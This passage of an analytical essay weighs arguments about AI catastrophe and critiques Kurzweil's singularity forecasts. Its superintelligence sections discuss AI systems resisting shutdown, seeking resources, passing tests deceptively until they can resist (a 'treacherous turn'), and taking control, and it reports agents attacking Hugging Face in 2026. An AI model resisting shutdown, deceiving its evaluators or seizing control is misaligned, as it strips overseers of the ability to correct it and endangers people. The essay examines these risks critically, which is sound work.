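Other critics doubted that anyone could choose what to ban. The philosopher Max More called the idea unrealistic in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that people can hardly judge technologies in advance when they still can't agree whether cars have been good on balance (reproduced in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*). But governments don't need to decide whether biology is good on balance before they forbid work on a deadlier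 smallpox.

Kurzweil also expects defences to keep pace with new threats. He cites computer viruses, which he estimates do less than a thousandth as much harm as computers and networks do good. Joy had already argued that a shield against hostile nanomachines might itself attack the biosphere, much as an immune system can attack the body. The comparison with computer viruses also understates the danger, because people can restore a computer from a backup. Kurzweil replies that a deadlier threat would bring a far more intense response.

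Covid-19 partly tested that reply. Scientists designed one of the vaccines within days of receiving the virus's genome, but the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused at least 3 million deaths in 2020, before most people could get a dose. Kurzweil (2024) later conceded in *The Promise and Peril of AI* that an AI general enough to stop an attack could also help carry one out.

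Joy's timetable was too fast. He thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, and it has not happened. Developments in biology have come closer to what he feared. In 2018, virologists working in Canada reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-ordered DNA fragments for about $100,000. Kurzweil claimed in 2004 that a routine college laboratory could make pathogens more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but no terrorist has made one. Either the work is harder than he thought, or the people who can do it very rarely want to.

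### The argument about superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom worried less about machines that multiply than about machines that are extremely good at reaching their goals. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares gave the bleakest version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They mean the title literally, at least for a superintelligence that developers make with anything like present methods. The argument rests on four premises:

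1. High intelligence does not guarantee good goals.
2. Most goals give a capable system reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown.
3. Training does not reliably install the goals that developers intend.
4. People could not correct a superintelligence after it had gone wrong.

The claim that intelligence guarantees no particular goals is conceptual, so people can assess it by reasoning alone. The claims about training and correction are empirical. The claim about resources and shutdown is partly conceptual and partly empirical, because it concerns both what follows from having a goal and whether real AI systems pursue goals consistently enough for this to apply to them.

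### Intelligence without good goals

The conceptual claim, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A chess program is a small-scale example. If a programmer reverses its scoring, the program will search for ways to lose as skilfully as it used to search for ways to win. Bostrom's famous example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which uses up the world, including its people, to make more.

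Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, is probably the best-known critic of such fears. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate, and that humans have that drive because they evolved as social animals. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford and earned one of the first doctorates in AI, made a similar complaint in an October 2026 interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026). He described the fear as machines coming alive, realising that people exploit them and rising up, and called it "complete and absolute nonsense".

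LeCun's point that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate supports the orthogonality thesis, because by the same reasoning it doesn't bring kindness either. Kaplan's objection doesn't apply to the argument made by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares, which doesn't require an AI to be conscious or resentful. As Lawfare explains in its review of the 2025 book, they mean that an AI "wants" something only in the sense that the chess engine Stockfish wants to win.

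The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a more serious objection in 2022. They argued that a system able to outthink people at everything should also be able to ask whether its goals are worth pursuing. They think alarmists assume broad intelligence when predicting what AI will be able to do, but narrow intelligence when predicting what it will want. But a system could examine its goals and keep them, as many clever and selfish people have done. The premise still holds, although it shows only that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible.

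### Resources and shutdown

Even a harmless goal gives a machine some reason to stay switched on. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, likes to say that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence and adds other things that would help a machine achieve almost any goal, such as more resources, better technology and protection against having its goals changed.

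A simple model shows why an AI might resist shutdown. Suppose an AI can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later choose among *n* others. If nobody knows its goal, we can treat each of the *n* + 1 outcomes as equally likely to be its favourite. The AI then prefers shutdown with probability 1/(*n* + 1), which is 10 percent when *n* is 9 and 1 percent when *n* is 99. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

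Two philosophical papers from 2025 dispute this premise. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out what agents with randomly chosen desires would do. He found that they would lean towards keeping their desires and having more choices later, but found no general tendency to gather resources or improve themselves. He concluded that Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe gets weak support at best.

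In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that a rational agent must protect its goals. Someone who gives up the ambition to become a pianist isn't irrational to stop practising, because they no longer have that goal. The obvious reply is that a person who cares about an outcome today has a reason to guard against changing their mind tomorrow, as people do when they lock their savings away for ten years.

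A bigger weakness is that the model assumes random goals. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, and an AI that truly wanted to obey would accept shutdown as part of its goal. In a public exchange in 2019, LeCun told Russell that only unbelievably stupid engineers would give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards. This is a good objection to the model, but it assumes that engineers know how to build the safeguards.

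In a January 2026 essay, Amodei instead objected to what he called the hidden assumption that AI systems pursue one coherent, narrow goal with monomaniacal focus. In *on the adolescence of technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter replied that alarmists had argued carefully for this conclusion, and that even a system with very complicated goals might behave that way. Amodei may well have been wrong to call the assumption hidden. But present AI systems often behave inconsistently, and no argument about ideal agents can establish how closely future systems will resemble ideal agents.

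### What training installs

Developers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until a modern AI behaves as they want, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares compare developers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its genes will shape its behaviour. Clearer Thinking's podcast episode with Soares, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), discusses the "alien drives" that might appear in systems that people have "grown" rather than "crafted".

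Different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. An AI whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is to earn high marks from its trainers will give the same answers as long as helpful answers earn high marks. They will behave differently only when another way to earn high marks appears.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an AI to play a video game in which it had to reach a coin, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned to run right rather than to reach the coin, and nothing in its earlier performance would have revealed the difference.

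Yudkowsky and Soares offer human evolution as a much larger example. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar and sex because those tastes helped them pass on their genes. Their descendants invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. On this analogy, a superintelligence might satisfy its trained desires in ways that have no place for people.

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected the comparison with evolution in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). Evolution could influence brains only indirectly, through genes, while developers can adjust an AI's internal workings directly, test the result and train it again. Chatbots also learn from human writing, so they pick up human ideas of what is decent. This is an advantage, and most chatbots are polite and helpful most of the time. But a system can understand what people value without caring about it, as a con artist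 does. Good behaviour in tests also becomes weaker evidence once a system can tell it is being tested.

The coin experiment shows that the failure happens, but not how often it would happen in a far more capable system or how bad the resulting goals would be. Most mistaken goals might cause only inconvenience. Yudkowsky and Soares need the stronger claim that nearly every mistake would be fatal in a sufficiently powerful system, and they support it mainly with analogies.

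### Correction afterwards

Engineers usually make things safe by learning from their failures. LeCun wrote in 2024 that nobody could have made long-haul jets safe before the turbojet was invented, and he expects AI to become safe in the same gradual way.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence is more like a space probe, which nobody can repair after launch. Developers can only test an AI while they can still switch it off, but their methods then have to work on one that can resist. A clever system with bad goals might also pass every test by behaving well until it could resist successfully, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

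An AI system's good behaviour can be some evidence that it is safe, because a system would be able to deceive clumsily before it could deceive perfectly, and the clumsy attempts would be visible. Developers may also learn to detect deception by examining a system's internal workings. The argument that deception would go undetected is much stronger if an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better ones, leaves only weeks between the clumsy attempts and the perfect ones.

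A superintelligence that tried to destroy humanity would also have to succeed. It would depend on chips, power stations and repair crews, so killing everyone in its first week would lead to its own shutdown. Alarmists answer that it could wait for robots to replace the crews, and that people would build the robots anyway because they are profitable. The need to wait makes a sudden massacre less plausible, but does little to reduce the risk over the following decades.

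Suppose that extinction requires four steps: someone builds a superintelligence, it has goals that conflict with human survival, it tries to take control, and people fail to stop it. If each step has a 90 percent probability, given that the earlier ones have happened, the probability of extinction is 0.9^4, or about 66 percent. At 50 percent per step, it is about 6 percent, and at 20 percent per step, it is 0.16 percent.

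These results lead to very different policies. In the optimists' best case, counting only people now alive, a one-year delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.72 percentage points. That is about a ninetieth of a 66 percent risk and about a ninth of a 6 percent risk, but a 0.16 percent risk is too small to be cut by that much.

Yudkowsky has long distrusted estimates that multiply the probabilities of a chain of steps, because people hesitate to assign very high probabilities and a long enough list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. There may also be several routes to the same disaster. But a story with many vivid details can seem more probable than it is.

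### Misuse, concentrated power and present harms

An AI that does exactly what its user wants could still cause a catastrophe. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the raw power that superintelligence would give people, along with easier access to dangerous technologies. This is Joy's argument about empowered individuals, with an AI adviser supplying the knowledge. Nielsen thinks it is a mistake to dismiss the whole risk because a rogue AI seems implausible, as many people do. He also worries that research into making AI obedient brings catastrophic capabilities sooner.

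If only a few people control the most capable systems, a lone terrorist is less of a worry, but those few people become a threat themselves. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. An army of obedient machines would remove that protection. Amodei's January 2026 essay compares advanced AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Quartz reads it as both a warning about concentrated capability and an advertisement for his company's position. Measures against misuse can make this danger worse, since the simplest way to keep AI from terrorists is to leave it with a handful of companies or governments.

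People might also lose control without a coup or rebellion. Joy quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that robot industries in a completely free market would bid up the price of land and energy until people could no longer afford to live. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments look after their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need would shrink if AI did the work. Moravec noted that taxes on the robots could support everyone, but this would work only while people had the political power to collect them.

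The AI ethics camp thinks this attention to the future is misplaced. Its concerns, according to Texas Public Radio, include biased hiring software, mass surveillance and the environmental impact of data centres. Some of these harms are easy to measure. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 35 percent of darker-skinned women, but for fewer than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men.

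In 2024, Gebru and Émile Torres took the criticism further, arguing that the hope of a machine utopia and the fear of extinction come from the same group of ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously). Fisher and Severini note that Gebru and Torres connect this outlook with second-wave eugenics. Gebru and Torres also argue that talk of extinction makes AGI seem inevitable and immensely important, which helps the companies that want to build it and draws attention away from people whom AI already harms.

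Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on where anyone's ideas came from. Engineers can test a bridge or a drug because they know what it is for. AGI is supposed to do everything, so nobody can specify the conditions in which it must be safe. They recommend building systems for defined tasks instead, and Yudkowsky could agree with both the argument and the recommendation.

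Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. In three survey experiments, they showed 10,800 people different news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. However, the experiments measured opinions, and a legislature with time for only one AI bill a year may still have to choose between addressing catastrophe and addressing immediate harms.

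### From the 2023 statement to "pacing the frontier"

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, and went on building more capable systems. The statement names no mechanism, probability or policy, so people who feared engineered plagues could agree with it, as could those who feared a rogue superintelligence. It is therefore good evidence that serious people were worried, but it lends little support to any particular argument about the danger.

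Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had asked laboratories in an open letter to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, but they didn't. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing down made little sense at the time, because the systems of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares using them for this research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

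Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

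Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Training would continue throughout. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China. That gives Beijing an obvious reason to distrust an offer of an agreement.

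Alberto describes the response in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported Amodei, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Sceptics noticed that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* adds that Musk's company xAI had raised $20 billion to go faster.

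*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely.

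Soares disagrees most with that last belief. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, he argued that the United States, China and other countries should work together to stop the development of superintelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks safety is achievable or how he would discover that he was wrong, and wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that every country joined. Mowshowitz also reports that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Joy predicted in 2000 that inspectors would meet this obstacle.

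## Ray Kurzweil's argument for a rupture in human history

Kurzweil rejected Joy's call to abandon whole fields of research partly because he thinks nobody could carry it out. He argues that technology speeds itself up and that two world wars and the Great Depression barely slowed it. He expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity around 2045. He has published hundreds of dated forecasts, so people can check his method against events.

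Kurzweil began forecasting because he was an inventor. In *The Singularity*, a talk for the website Edge, he compares inventing to surfing, because most inventions fail through bad timing (Kurzweil, 2001). His successful inventions include a flatbed scanner and a reading machine for blind people.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) defines the singularity as technological change so fast and profound that it is "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He expects growth to stay finite but to look infinite to people who can't keep up with it. He also thinks civilisation will remain human, since people will merge with machines they designed. Enhanced people might therefore be able to understand rapid progress that unenhanced people would see as a rupture.

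### S-curves and their successors

Kurzweil accepts that every technology eventually reaches a limit. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum. Transistors replaced them, followed by integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Each of these technologies followed an S-curve. Kurzweil claims that a new technology arrives whenever the old one slows down, so progress across the whole series stays exponential. He calls this the law of accelerating returns.

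Kurzweil gives two reasons for expecting new technologies to keep replacing old ones. Better tools help people design the next generation of tools, as computers help engineers design chips. Successful technologies also attract money, which pays for more research.

Neither reason guarantees that a successor will arrive on time, or at all. The fastest way to travel went from horses to trains to propeller planes to jets, and in 1960 a forecaster could have fitted an exponential curve to their speeds. Airliners today fly no faster than they did then. Concorde flew faster, but it stopped flying in 2003 and no other supersonic airliner has replaced it.

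Kurzweil's simplest model has two quantities: *W*, people's knowledge of how to build computers, and *V*, the computing power that a given sum buys. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to *V*. Leaving out the constants that link them, this gives

d*W*/d*t* = *V* = *W*,

which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil calls this "double" exponential growth. The formula he prints for it actually simplifies to a constant raised to the power *t*², which grows more slowly than a double exponential, but his assumptions do lead to the result he wants.

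The outcome depends heavily on how much computing power each addition to knowledge brings. If *V* grows only as the square root of *W*, because the easy improvements come first, *W* grows as the square of time and there is no explosion. If *V* grows as *W*², *W* reaches infinity at a finite date. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002) reproduces an exchange in which Moravec argued for a steeper relationship, because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. Kurzweil remarks on how easily the formulas produce a true mathematical singularity, but they can produce stagnation just as easily, so his law has to be supported with data.

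### The evidence from computing and genes

Kurzweil's best data concern the price of computing. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy with each of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. The machines used five successive kinds of hardware: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only integrated circuits.

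In 2001, Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional, massively parallel computing would take over. This was roughly half right. Chipmakers still shrink transistors, though with much more difficulty, and most of the recent gains for AI have come from chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Carbon nanotubes have not replaced silicon, as he expected they would. But he was right that computing would keep getting cheaper after transistors became harder to shrink.

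The claim that growth itself speeds up has proved less accurate. The formula that Kurzweil fitted to his 49 machines gives about 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations a second for $1,000 in 2000, and 2.3 × 10¹⁶ in 2024. In talks since 2024 he has said the actual figure is about half a trillion calculations a second per dollar, or 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, which is about 45 times less. At that level, computing power per dollar has doubled roughly every 16 months since 2000. Under the formula, it would have doubled every 12 or 13 months on average, speeding up to every 11.

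Even his figure is generous, because it seems to count very low-precision arithmetic, which suits AI but not much else. For ordinary precision, the research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that graphics chips' performance per dollar doubled only about every two and a half years. So performance per dollar has kept growing exponentially, but the rate of growth has not itself kept rising exponentially.

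The trend could not have continued for the whole century anyway. By 2100 the formula gives about 10⁵⁸ calculations a second for $1,000. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, so $1,000 would have to buy a computer weighing more than 40,000 tonnes and running at that limit. Kurzweil wrote in the same essay that computing would not approach its physical limits in this century.

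Kurzweil's other favourite example is gene sequencing, which shows why he thinks experts are too pessimistic. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) recounts that in 1990 biologists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many doubted that anyone could finish it in fifteen years. At a constant pace it would have taken 10,000 years. If the pace doubles every year, the total after *n* years is 2^*n* − 1 ten-thousandths, which passes 10,000 in the fourteenth year. The project finished on time. Sequencing one person's genome cost around $100 million in 2001 and costs less than $1,000 today.

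### The milestone chart

To show that acceleration is much older than computers, Kurzweil plots about two dozen milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Each step along either axis multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the first life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the Web.

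Almost any list of important events would produce a line like this if its author chose a similar number of events from each tenfold stretch of time. For example, events that happened 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago are separated by gaps of 900,000, 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years, which fall on a straight line whatever the events are. People also remember recent events better and find them more important. In the chart, the telephone, electricity and radio share one point, while the personal computer has its own.

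Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, pointed out in 2006 that the chart would show a singularity close at hand whenever it was drawn. A historian in 1900 could have drawn the same line, with the gaps shrinking towards 1900. The horizontal axis measures time backwards from the present, so the events always crowd together near the present.

Kurzweil anticipated the charge that he had picked events to fit the trend. He combined fifteen lists, including ones from Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend with more scatter. Modis then grouped the events from such lists into 28 milestones and got a similar result.

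Kurzweil's use of fifteen lists is a good answer to the suspicion that he cheated, but it doesn't solve the problem of hindsight. All the lists come from people living at about the same time, who share the same reasons for dividing the recent past more finely. At least two are by specialists in human evolution, who naturally list more events as humans appear. Combining the lists averages out individual quirks but doesn't remove a bias that they all share.

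The chart also doesn't support the rate of acceleration that Kurzweil assumes for the future. He thinks the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every decade. Doubling that often over the past thousand years would have multiplied the rate by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The doubling time must therefore have been much longer in the past, as he accepts, and his chart can't show how short it is now.

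### 20,000 years of progress in one century

Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He doesn't show the calculation in the 2001 essay, but it is easy to reconstruct. If the rate doubles every decade, it is 2 at the end of the first decade, 4 at the end of the second and 1,024 at the end of the tenth. Counting each whole decade at its closing rate gives

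10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

This overstates the total, because the rate reaches its closing value only on the last day of each decade. If the rate grows continuously, the total is (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years. The table compares the methods with the figures Kurzweil published.

| Method | 1900 to 2000 | 2000 to 2025 | 2000 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decade at its opening rate | 10 years | 50 years | 10,230 years |
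| Continuous growth | 14.4 years | 67 years | 14,800 years |
| Each decade at its closing rate | 20 years | 100 years | 20,460 years |
| Kurzweil's figures | 25 (2001), 20 (2005) | 100 years | about 20,000 years |

The closing rate reproduces three of his four figures. It does not reproduce the 25 years of progress that he credited to the twentieth century in 2001, which he changed to about 20 in the 2005 book. He may not have used this method, though, since he also says that the acceleration is increasing. Continuous growth would also give about 20,000 years of progress if the doubling time were 9.5 years instead of ten.

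Either 14,800 or 20,000 years of progress would mean a rupture, so the difference between them matters far less than the doubling time. If the rate of progress doubles every twenty years, the century brings only about 900 years of progress. Nobody has measured the doubling time for technology as a whole, because nobody has a unit of progress.

In the Edge talk, Kurzweil said that the next 25 years would bring four times the progress of the twentieth century. The first quarter of the century is now over, so people can compare the forecast with their experience. The twentieth century brought antibiotics, air travel, nuclear power and computers, and put electric light and running water into most homes in rich countries. The years since 2001 have brought smartphones, cheap sequencing, mRNA vaccines and capable AI. These are impressive, but it is hard to see how they amount to four times as much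 progress. Someone who counts only information technology could make a much better case for the forecast.

### Six epochs

Kurzweil fits this acceleration into a history of the universe that he divides into six epochs, according to where information is stored and processed:

1. Physics and chemistry: information in the structure of atoms and molecules.
2. Biology: information in DNA.
3. Brains: information in patterns of nerve cells.
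4. Technology: information in hardware and software.
5. The merger of technology with human intelligence.
6. The universe "wakes up", as intelligence spreads out from Earth and turns ordinary matter into computers.

Each epoch creates the means for the next. DNA built brains, for example, and brains invented technology. The singularity begins with the fifth epoch.

Kurzweil's first four epochs are a reasonable summary of the past, but they give little reason to expect the last two. Evolution has no general tendency towards brains, and bacteria have thrived without them for more than three billion years. Kurzweil calls evolution the purpose of life, and he describes freeing the mind from biology as a spiritual quest. He insists that his predictions don't depend on these beliefs, and that economic competition is the main force behind technology.

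Kurzweil's sixth epoch implies that civilisations fill their surroundings with intelligence within a few centuries of inventing computers. If the galaxy contained many civilisations, astronomers should have noticed some by now. Kurzweil discusses this problem at length and concludes that we are probably the first. But finding no others would be just as unsurprising if they exist and his law doesn't hold for them.

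More, who shares most of Kurzweil's hopes, warned in their 2002 dialogue that people might treat the singularity religiously, as a "Future Rapture", and stop taking responsibility for the future or even for their own health. Kurzweil agreed that passivity was a danger, but suggested that the human longing for salvation might exist in anticipation of the singularity.

### Why 2045?

An exponential curve has no special point where growth suddenly becomes explosive, though Kurzweil often writes that technology is reaching one, which he calls the "knee of the curve". The position of the knee depends on the scale of the graph. If the same exponential is plotted up to 2005 or up to 2105, with the vertical axis adjusted to fit, the bend appears near the right-hand edge each time.

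Kurzweil's own parable unintentionally illustrates the same point. The owner of a lake goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1 percent of the water, and returns to find the whole lake covered and his fish dead. The pads had been doubling at the same rate throughout, and the disaster came at a definite time because the lake was limited in size.

Kurzweil's best reply is that the capacity of human brains hardly changes, so if machine capacity keeps growing, it must eventually overtake them. He estimates the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, based on 100 billion nerve cells with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. Even large errors in this estimate make little difference to the date. If the brain were a thousand times more complex than he thinks, machines would overtake it only about nine years later, and if it were a million times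 more complex, 17 years later.

This explains why machines should match human capacity at some point, but not why the singularity should come in 2045. He told More that human-level AI in 2029 would not transform human identity immediately, and that nanotechnology, brain research and other fields would need longer to mature. In the 2005 book, he also projects that by the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, about the capacity of all human brains together. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, the machines built in a year will have a billion times that capacity.

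The threshold of a billion is a matter of choice. If capacity doubles every year, a threshold of a million would make the date about ten years earlier, and a threshold of a trillion would make it about ten years later. Kurzweil used to say that merging with AI would multiply human intelligence a billionfold by 2045. In a lecture at MIT in October 2025, he said a millionfold but kept the date. So 2045 is better understood as a rough guess at when the changes will seem overwhelming than as the result of a calculation.

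More computing capacity also doesn't mean proportionally more intelligence. Kurzweil acknowledges this when he calls the hardware necessary but not sufficient.

### Computing and everything else

Probably the most important objection to Kurzweil's argument came from More, who argued that the parts of society move at different speeds and the slow ones hold back the fast ones. Electricity and the telephone took decades to have widespread effects. Companies that buy powerful new software often get little out of it because they don't change how people work.

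Kurzweil accepted that technology advances at different speeds but denied that the slow parts hold back the fast ones. He pointed out that some farmers still plough with oxen, and this has never stopped Intel from designing better processors. He also argued that people adopt each new technology faster than the last, and he compared resistance to stones in a stream, which the water flows around.

The example of the oxen works because Intel doesn't need the farmers, but it doesn't apply when the slow step is part of the same process. Suppose a new medicine takes ten years, two to find the molecule and eight to test it on animals and people. If AI finds the molecule in a day, the medicine still takes eight years. Developers might speed up the trials too, but only within the biological limits that Amodei describes.

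By Kurzweil's own figures, progress is uneven even within computing. In 2002 he estimated that software developers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. At those rates, productivity would improve 16-fold over 24 years and price-performance 16-million-fold. He conceded that technologies not based on information improve more slowly still, but he expects more and more of them to become information technologies, as biology did with sequencing. Sequencing a genome is now cheap, but most diseases are still not easy to cure.

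### His forecasting record

Kurzweil's record gives good reason to take him seriously as a forecaster. In a 1990 book he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. In 2010 he graded 147 forecasts for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 essentially correct, meaning a year or two late, for a combined 86 percent. He counted 17 as partly correct and three as wrong.

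Other people have been much less generous in judging the forecasts. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements, asked volunteers to judge them, and published the results in 2013. About 42 percent of the judgements were "true" or "weakly true", and slightly more were "false" or "weakly false". That is still respectable for forecasts made ten years ahead, although some were fairly safe predictions in 1999.

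In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019 from the same book. This time only about a quarter of the judgements were favourable, and more than half were plainly "false". The decline is a problem for Kurzweil's theory that people overestimate change in the short term and underestimate it in the long term because they think in straight lines. His own forecasts got worse over the longer period, and when he was wrong he had usually expected too much change.

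Kurzweil's texts from the early 2000s contain other forecasts whose dates have passed. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil said it would take five to ten years. His *Accelerating Intelligence* predicts that computers will disappear by 2009 and that glasses and contact lenses will write images directly onto the retina.

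| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A supercomputer with the brain's capacity by 2010 | About two years late |
| The same capacity for $1,000 by about 2023 | About 40 times short in 2024, on Kurzweil's own figure |
| Retinal displays replace ordinary computers by 2009 | Wrong |
| Eating freely without weight gain by 2008 to 2013 | Powerful weight-loss drugs came in 2021, but they work mainly by reducing appetite |
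| Life expectancy rises by more than a year every year by 2011 | American life expectancy rose by less than two years between 2000 and 2023 |
| Economic growth rate doubles about every decade | American growth has averaged about 2 percent a year since 2000, below the 3.5 percent he started from |

Kurzweil's predictions are usually close for the capacity of computers but much too early for changes in bodies, habits and economies. He was still closer than Watson on the weight-loss drugs.

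He was wrong about the stock market too. In January 2001 he wrote that share prices ought to triple once investors understood exponential growth, and that the boom of the 1990s was not a bubble. By October 2002 the Nasdaq index, made up largely of technology companies, had lost more than half its value. In the 2005 book he described the same boom as a bubble whose prices had far outpaced even exponential growth. He added, correctly, that people had continued to adopt the internet throughout the crash.

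### How 2029 looks now

Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In a *Guardian* interview that June, he called 2029 conservative but said AI might take a few years longer to surpass the best people at a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays.

Few experts agreed with Kurzweil's date of 2029 when he chose it in 1999, but many more find it plausible today. In a large survey of AI researchers in 2022, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. When the organisers repeated the survey a year later, that date had moved 13 years earlier to 2047, still 18 years after Kurzweil's.

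Kurzweil originally predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge holds typed conversations with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that after five-minute conversations, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass by 2029 under much harder rules, which give each of three judges two hours with every candidate. A chatbot that can keep up small talk for five minutes may still fail the two-hour test, and passing even that would not prove that it can do everything people can.

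If the date turns out to be right, Kurzweil will have been partly wrong about how we would get there. He allowed for other paths but relied on reverse engineering the brain, and he expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and maps of every connection between nerve cells within the decade. In 2024 scientists completed such a map for the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 nerve cells, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Today's leading AI systems instead learned mainly from enormous quantities of human writing.

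Kurzweil was right about the more basic point that cheap computing would make human-level AI possible sooner than most experts thought. Companies now train models with amounts of computation that nobody could have afforded in 2001. Success in 2029 would therefore be real evidence for the part of his argument about computers.

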